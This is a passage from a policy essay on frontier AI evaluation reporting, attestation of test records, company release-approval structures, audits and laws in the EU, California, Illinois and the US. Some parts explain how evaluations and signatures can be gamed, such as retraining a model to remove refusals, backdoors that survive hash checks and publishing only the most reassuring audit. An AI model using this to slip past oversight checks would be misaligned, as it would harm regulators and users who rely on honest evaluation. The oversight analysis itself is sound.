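A cap makes sense for released weights, and also for a hosted model when nobody has had time to check the safeguards or when the test closely resembles the harm, such as completing a whole simulated attack rather than answering multiple-choice questions. In either case, it works best if outsiders run the test and every competitor faces the same limit. Otherwise, the cap mostly puts the company that measured honestly at a disadvantage. For a hosted model with proven safeguards, access levels with scores fixed in advance are better, because they prevent the decision from being argued over in launch week and still let defenders use the model.

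The maximum score for a model with downloadable weights also needs an especially wide safety margin, because other people will keep improving the model and the developer cannot withdraw it after a later test.

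## What must a report contain, and what can a signature prove?

Readers couldn't check Larch's conclusion from its evaluation report. The report left out the token budget, so the seventeen failures in twenty attempts might only mean that the testers stopped each run too early. It also omitted that the staff chose the threshold after seeing the result.

### What a reader needs

| The report should give | Without it, a reader can't tell |
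|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Whether the company tested the model it released |
| Results with and without safeguards | Whether a low score reflects ignorance or refusal |
| The content of the test, with a sample question | Whether the test resembles any part of a real attack |
| The elicitation effort, including tools, prompts and token budget | Whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would |
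| The number of trials and the margin of error | Whether luck could explain the score |
| Human scores, and who the people were | Whether 60 per cent is alarming or trivial |
| The threshold, and when the company fixed it | Whether the company moved it afterwards |
| The reasoning from score to conclusion | Whether a different score would have changed anything |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned a list much like this into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, results, baselines, and interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it gives the minimum information and a full point if it also gives most of the rest.

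On thresholds, for example, a report must at least state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence and state whether the company set them before running the test. In the standard's sample answer, a fictional company registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. A higher score would only mean that more testing was needed.

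Other criteria concern the people who interpreted the results. The report should state how long they had to do this before the release, and whether any of them disagreed. In the sample answer on disagreement, three of a safety team's eight members dispute the company's risk rating, and the report gives their reasons. Few companies would want to publish that, but it would help readers judge how close the decision was.

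McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on even one criterion that applies. But they allow a company to leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

The standard doesn't yet cover uplift trials or expert red-teaming, which are often better evidence about a biological threshold than any benchmark. A company could also get a perfect score for honestly describing a useless test, because the score applies only to the reporting.

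### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should test each model before and after adding safeguards, and report both sets of results. They illustrated this with four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each correctly answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent.

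The knowledge test alone would have made those two models look equally dangerous. Both o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15 per cent of the requests, so they would have looked equally safe if only refusals had been tested. But Gemini got only 45 per cent of the chemistry questions right, so an attacker who broke through its safeguards would have gained less than from o1.

Outside testers now assess both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. On SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge, the model scored higher than all the human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that this later model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while the best models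 refuse more than 90 per cent. Its safeguards rarely blocked biologists' safe requests, 99 per cent of which it answered.

A model doesn't always score higher without its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 did better with them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training a model not to refuse can also make it less capable. A company that tests only the version without safeguards could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

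### What published reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, including 8 that were met fully by at least one.

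Those totals take the best treatment of each criterion from any test in any of the three reports. Single tests did much worse.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 | 19 |

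Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress, but it had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI disclosed the format but did not explain what it might hide. That omission was more of a problem than carelessness, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

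Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and showed that it was somewhat better than they were. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a company that never states what would change its conclusion can fit that conclusion to any score. Anthropic came closest, giving thresholds for individual tests without explaining how they would combine.

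The sample is small, and all three researchers helped write STREAM, the standard they graded the reports against, though they let the companies' safety teams challenge the grades. The reports predate the standard. The researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

Nobody appears to have graded the 2026 reports in the same way. The Future of Life Institute compared newer reports in November 2025, but by its own criteria. There are signs of improvement. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes warning scores, so readers can at least see which results would have worried the company.

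### What the EU asks for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) calls for much of what those three reports lacked. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can choose to follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, or show compliance by other means. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

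A developer that follows the Code must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes each version of the model, how the developer tested it, how hard the developer tried to elicit its abilities, and how its scores compare with human baselines. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice matters because the developer could otherwise pick flattering samples.

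The report must also compare the risks of the fully elicited model with the risks once safeguards are in place, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. In it, the developer must justify the release by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, who influenced the decision, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail.

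Most of this detail goes only to the AI Office, which receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public may get a summary. Restricting the full report is a reasonable way to handle dangerous test questions, but it also prevents outside researchers from correcting mistakes in it.

### Three statements that one signature may cover

If a senior manager signs the last page of Larch's report, the manager could be vouching for any of three statements, and a reader needs to know which one.

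| Statement | What the signer has to know |
|---|---|
| The testers ran the test as described | Which files they used, what settings they chose, and what happened in every run |
| The result places the model below the threshold | What the threshold means, how good the test and the elicitation were, and how large the error could be |
| Release is acceptable | How well the safeguards work, who will get the model, what good it will do, and how much harm people should have to accept |

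An engineer who watched all twenty runs can truthfully confirm that Larch succeeded in three of them without knowing whether three is too many. A biologist might accept the account of the uplift trial but think the trial had too few volunteers to rule anything out. And a developer can consider it acceptable to release a model that is above a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra.

A single signature under the whole report blurs these differences. Readers may take an engineer's careful record of the runs as support for a release decision that the engineer had no part in. A separate signature for each statement would be better, regardless of who should sign.

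An attestation is a signed statement, made by a person or a machine, that a fact is true. Machines can do a lot to support the claim that testers ran a test as described, but very little to support the other two claims, which depend on judgement.

### Signing a test record

A digital signature can tie a test result to one model. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one of the model's weights gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. The company can safely publish the hash because the weights can't be worked out from it.

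Larch's developer would use it like this:

1. The testers calculate the hash of the model's weights and of every file in the test, including the tasks, the simulated network and the scoring program.
2. They write a record containing these hashes, the settings (such as the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts) and the results.
3. They sign the record with a private key, a secret number that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact record and that nobody has altered it since.
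4. Before the launch, the deployment system calculates the hash of the weights it is about to load. It goes ahead only if a validly signed record contains the same hash.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a similar gate for companies that build on other people's models and software. It would admit a file, block it, or, if the evidence is incomplete, quarantine it for someone to examine. They have published the design but no results from using it yet. They also warn that a model whose hash matches may still contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only after a rare trigger.

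The copy of Larch that the testers retrained has different weights from the model that the company wants to sell, so their hashes will never match. A gate that requires matching hashes would therefore block every release that followed a proper test. The record must contain both hashes and evidence of how the testers made one model from the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a tamper-resistant history of changes, which could show that one model is a slightly modified version of another.

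A company can also use a hash to show that it set its threshold before the test, even if it keeps the threshold secret until afterwards. It publishes the hash of a document stating the threshold, runs the test, and then releases the document so that anyone can check it against the hash. The document should include random text, or outsiders could find the threshold by hashing likely numbers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations, lists hashes of unpublished plans among the ways to support transparency. If Larch's developer had published such a hash, its staff could not have chosen a threshold of three successes after the test without outsiders being able to tell.

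None of this stops the testers from lying. If they write down two successes instead of three, the signature on the false record will be valid.

### Letting the hardware sign

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) make it harder to lie by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware measures the software loaded into the environment and signs the measurement with a key that nobody should be able to extract.

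The method also helps when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to share its weights because the auditor might leak them, and the auditor doesn't want to share its questions because the developer might train the model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) calls this the dual confidentiality dilemma.

In an attestable audit, the protected environment creates a pair of encryption keys and proves to the developer and the auditor which software it is running. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the environment can decrypt them. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. When someone later uses the model in another protected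 environment, each answer can come with proof that the audited model produced it.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. For comparison, they ran the same model on an ordinary processor without protection, and an uncompressed version on a graphics chip (GPU), the kind of hardware AI models normally run on.

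| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test, % | 51.4 | 52.6 | 58.9 |
| Toxic answers, % | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The test results were close to those on the ordinary processor, so the protection itself had little effect on them. Running the tests on the protected processor cost 2.2 times as much as on the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. (The paper's summary mistakenly gives the second figure as 21.7, which is the cost of the ordinary processor relative to the GPU.) At the prototype's speed, the 100 million tokens allowed for one attempt at The Last Ones would take about 21 months and cost $5,800. The GPU would process them in under six days for $120.

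Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, which a company could easily afford for an important test. The obstacle in 2025 was that the leading models are too large for one GPU, and protected GPUs could not work together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still called this the central limitation in April. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes a system that protects several GPUs at once and encrypts the links between them.

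AI companies have made little visible use of this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI do not document running their models in a protected environment, and none of the four vendors it studied offers NVIDIA's protection through its public interface. So even if a company ran an attestable audit today, its customers could not check that they were using the audited model.

The prototype might be extended to address the problem of the retrained copy. Before the audit, the protected environment can compress a model and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues say this step could also cover further training. Larch's developer could then remove the model's refusals inside the environment, test the result, and have a signed statement that the tested copy came from the model on sale.

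### Valid signatures on bad tests

A valid signature shows where a record came from and that nobody has changed it, but the signature on a test that is too easy, too short or irrelevant is just as valid as the signature on a careful one. If AISI had run Zero Energy in protected hardware, for example, the hardware would have signed the results despite the misconfigured router. Scher and Thiergart similarly distinguish secure evaluation, which they regard as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, from effective evaluation, which they regard as a long-term scientific project.

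Protected hardware may make good elicitation harder. Skilled testers read what the model did, change their prompts and tools, and sometimes retrain the model, but an attestable audit runs a program that both sides approved beforehand. Scher and Thiergart think that protected hardware could perhaps allow more freedom, but that specifying what the testers may do and see would be complicated. They suggest instead sending inspectors to a data centre that both sides trust. For uplift trials, the hardware could at most confirm what the model told the volunteers, not what they then did in the laboratory.

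A signed result also doesn't show how many other results there were. A developer could run ten valid audits and publish only the most reassuring one. *Evaluation Cards* asks whether testers ran evaluations that they did not report. Protected hardware could help answer that only if the rules required every run to appear in the public log before it started.

Finally, everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Researchers have found several ways to attack protected environments, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which result to trust. But an attacker could then steal both the model and the questions by breaking into any one of the systems.

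### When the hash doesn't track the model's abilities

Any further training changes the hash, and so does compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. Most such changes are harmless, and a company that had to repeat every test after each one would struggle to fix bugs. But small changes can't all be exempt from testing, because a small amount of retraining may be enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Someone has to decide which kinds of change require a new test, preferably before the company wants to make such a change.

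A deployed system can also change while the hash of its weights stays the same, which is harder to notice than the reverse. A model can do more than it could in the test if it has a web browser, better hacking software or a larger token budget. Safeguards can change too, since many of them are separate programs. For instance, the hash of the weights might be the same for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

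A developer can deal with part of this by hashing the filters, tools and settings along with the weights, and having the deployment system check them. That works for a service the developer runs, except that customers often connect the model to their own tools. It doesn't work for downloadable weights, which run outside the developer's control.

The EU's Code relies on updated reports rather than hashes. A developer must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. The developer is normally the first to judge whether a change is material, so a new tool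 that it wrongly considers minor could go unreported for months.

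## Who signs and decides today?

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on releasing a model, while Anthropic's shares that decision with another employee. Neither company needs an outside tester's agreement first.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | In-house experts | Staff, in separate reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Who comments on it | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders |
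| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who else can stop a release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only if the case for release relies heavily on competitors' risks | The board |
| What follows if staff break the policy | An investigation, corrective action and a report to the board | An investigation and corrective action |

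Anthropic last revised its rules in July 2026. OpenAI's rules date from April 2025, and the company has promised to change them. Neither policy requires anyone to sign a report by name. Anthropic's two approvers decide together, in a single approval, whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans, including the release, can go ahead.

### Approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's formal procedure applies to its periodic Risk Reports, which cover all the models it has released to the public. The company's experts write the draft, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

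Anthropic can easily launch a model between two Risk Reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than the models covered by Anthropic's published risk analyses, the company must publish an analysis of it too. The policy sets out no approval procedure for that analysis, only a rule that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions to deploy a model.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees elect a majority of the board, normally receive a Risk Report after the two approvers have made their decision. But both bodies must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from competitors' models. That argument deserves the extra scrutiny. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two approvers, also makes the judgement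 calls about how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether this check on their own decision is required.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a model that could replace the company's researchers or that has dramatically sped up AI progress, and its public version must leave out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. A model that had reached only a biological threshold would not require a review. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trust gained both powers in April 2026, according to the policy's record of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

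The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it can publish its criticisms as long as it leaves out confidential details. But the reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and they have 30 days to comment. A damaging review could embarrass the company or prompt the board to act, but the reviewers cannot block a model's deployment.

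Anthropic employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the company's conclusions were right.

The policy sets no penalty for a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic itself judged that the risk had been minimal. It then relaxed the rule it had broken, extending the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. More time may well have produced better tests.

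### Approval at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model.

The group cannot delay that decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. A member who kept objecting to launches could lose their seat within a year.

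There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. If advisers could delay a launch indefinitely, they could decide the outcome without being responsible for it, and OpenAI's rules at least make clear who is responsible. But independent advice is most valuable when the chief executive doesn't want to hear it, and an adviser whose position depends on the chief executive has a reason to keep quiet.

The board is the stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy does not explicitly give its board such power, although a company's directors can usually overrule its chief executive.

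OpenAI (2026) describes its older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but its newer Frontier Governance Framework sets out who is legally responsible. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. A regulator knows which company to pursue if a report turns out to be wrong, but the framework doesn't name a person who vouched for the report.

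### What twelve companies have put in writing

Google DeepMind has published much less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind's framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The company may have a clear internal procedure, but an outsider can't tell from that phrase who approves a release, who could block it or who would answer for a mistake.

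Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention it and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. One researcher scored governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

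| Company | Executive risk officer, % | Internal audit, % | Governance overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75 | 25 | 49 |
| G42 | 25 | 25 | 38 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| NVIDIA | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Naver | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| xAI | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Magic | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cohere | 25 | 0 | 7 |
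| Median | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer, a senior manager whose job is to oversee risk, was 0 per cent. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored 0 per cent on internal audit, in which employees examine whether the company's controls work and are independent of the managers they check.

The companies did much better at explaining how they reach a decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. They said far less about who could challenge the decision, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

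These scores measure what companies have published, so a company that has strong internal checks but doesn't describe them would score badly. Some scores required fine judgements, such as whether to give a vague sentence 25 or 50 per cent. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers only had to check that a framework didn't mention something. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance, so that ranking deserves some caution.

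The researchers scored an older version of Anthropic's policy and couldn't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. Under the current policy, the officer approves releases, interprets the rules and is among those who receive staff complaints about breaches. Banks usually keep their chief risk officer separate from the managers who take the risks, so that someone senior who didn't make a decision can object to it. Anthropic's officer has authority but isn't independent in this sense. The policy partly accounts for this by allowing complaints about the officer to go to a board member.

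### The signatures California almost required

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required a developer to send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The officer would have had to describe how they had checked compliance and which materials they had reviewed, so they could not have signed honestly without doing some of that work.

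The bill also required a yearly outside audit starting in 2026. The lead auditor, the named individual who certifies the results, had to sign the report. The bill prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in it.

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. An officer who certified compliance would therefore have been vouching, at least indirectly, that the release was acceptable.

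SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires neither signature. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on new models, but they don't have to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require an audit either, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under both laws, developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, so a developer could comply by describing a very modest arrangement.

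### What an Illinois auditor will certify

Illinois brought back the requirement for an auditor's signature in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law otherwise follows the same template as California's and New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws.

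From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million the year before. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its own premises.

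The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any important deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The lead auditor then signs the report to certify the results.

That signature certifies that the company complied with the law, not that any particular model is safe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the requirement as "safety audits of frontier AI models", a phrase that is easy to misread. The audit covers one section of the law, which requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover the rules on reporting safety incidents, which are in a different section.

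The law requires a developer to explain how it defines its thresholds but lets the developer choose them. Suppose Larch's developer had written a framework that counted a model as dangerous only if it succeeded in at least nineteen of twenty attempts on the cyber range. Larch succeeded three times, so the company could have released it without extra safeguards, and an auditor could truthfully have certified that the company followed its rules. Another developer with a harmless model might get a worse report because it missed the 30-day deadline for publishing a change to its framework.

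The audit comes closest to assessing safety when it checks compliance with the ban on materially false or misleading statements. If a company told the public that a model posed little catastrophic risk when its own tests suggested otherwise, the auditor would have good reason to report a violation. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a developer that honestly underestimated its model's risks could receive a clean report.

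A yearly audit will also come too late to affect most releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so one audit could cover several models already on sale. The auditor has no power to delay a launch. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general.

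Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company that the audit rule covers has $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of that. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity from a critical audit than about the fine.

Finding qualified auditors may be difficult. Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires. The two groups could work together on one audit, but a single lead auditor would still have to certify the results, including parts that someone else was better qualified to judge.

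The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about individual models, because a developer that follows it must justify each release in a report to the AI Office. The Code requires companies to assign internal responsibility for managing and overseeing risk, but it does not require a named person to sign the report. Its "signatories" are companies. The EU's AI Act also allows larger fines than Illinois does, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

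### A federal test without a veto

The US government has a separate process for models with advanced hacking skills. President Trump established it on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking those skills and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

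Developers choose whether to take part. They can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before its first limited release to other trusted partners. The government could therefore have a model well before the public does. Developers can also work with officials to choose the partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure.

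The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. If the NSA found a model alarming, officials could share their assessment with the developer, but the order would not let them block the launch. However, ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls to restrict Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline. A developer that cooperates fully with the voluntary process therefore can't be sure that the government won't restrict its model.

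The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, objects that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. If the NSA set the threshold too high, the same agency would then report that few models had reached it. Secrecy makes such a mistake harder to correct, because outside researchers can't examine a classified benchmark as they can AISI's published results. Some of the tasks need to stay secret, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already has a part in the process, could still set the threshold while the NSA ran the tests.

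The objection would be more serious if the government could block a release based on the test. For now, a mistake by the NSA would mainly affect which models the government sees early and which defenders get to use them first. But a dangerous model that the NSA wrongly left out could still reach the public before anyone had used it to find and fix flaws in critical software.

### Outside auditors by the end of the year

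Some companies have agreed to hire auditors well before Illinois requires it. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September.

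For some of these companies, this would be a considerable change from what they had previously put in writing. Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI scored zero on internal audit in the study by Stelling and colleagues, and Meta scored 10 per cent on outside audit. An auditor hired under the accord could begin work a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

How much the auditors achieve will depend on what they have to check. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

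## Who should sign, and who should answer for errors?

The six companies in the White House accord must hire auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors will certify. The evaluators who ran the tests, a company executive or a government examiner could also sign an evaluation report. Some of these people know the facts and others can stop a release, but few have both that knowledge and that power without a stake in the result.

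### The evaluators who ran the tests

Only the people who ran a test know how many attempts they made, which ones they cut short and what they changed along the way. If Larch's testers had discarded an earlier batch of runs, they would know, but an executive who read the finished report might not.

But although evaluators can put a warning in the report or resign, they can't stop a launch. An employee who refuses to sign also has to worry about keeping their job. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including Astra's system card, resigned some weeks after Astra's release. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

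People close to the facts can also misreport them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on an internal survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Evaluators should sign the raw results as well as the summary, because outsiders need the original answers to check a count.

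### A named company officer

An executive can delay a launch, and a named executive can't later say that "the company" decided. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require each leading developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. But ARI does not ask that officer to sign for each release, so the officer could maintain the framework without ever personally vouching for Larch.

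An executive who gains from a successful launch has a reason to read ambiguous test results favourably. That is a good argument against letting the executive certify the results, but a weaker one against making the executive sign the deployment decision. If other people have already certified the results, the executive's stake can distort the decision but not the record behind it.

The officer must have the authority to say no. Otherwise a company could give the title to someone junior, who would take the blame for the chief executive's choice.

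### An independent auditor

The developer usually chooses the outside auditor and often pays for the audit, so although the auditor in principle gains nothing from a launch, one who reports too many problems may lose the client. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

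ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from any one developer. A strict cap would be hard to meet because ARI intends its rules for only a handful of developers. Under a 10 per cent cap, an auditor would need at least ten clients, so it would also have to take on other work, which would favour large consultancies over specialist non-profits.

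METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, values this access at millions of dollars. Gyges also objects that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that its own staff have friends at those companies. METR had disclosed both ties. Gyges traces some of METR's grant money back to investors in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that the money was meant to reach METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

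METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that it can resist such pressure. Gyges also complains that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, and six of them now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026. Placing six people at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 36 people, about as many as METR employs.

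### What an outside signatory must be able to see

Even a fully independent auditor can sign a worthless report if the developer shows them too little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. White-box access lets them examine all of those workings and retrain the model.

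Those probabilities can matter near a threshold. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of giving the right one-word answer to a dangerous question. Evaluators who ask twenty times have a 36 per cent chance of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, they could read the 5 per cent directly. Grey-box access helps much less with a 32-step attack, where the model has to make thousands of choices.

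| Access level | Model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
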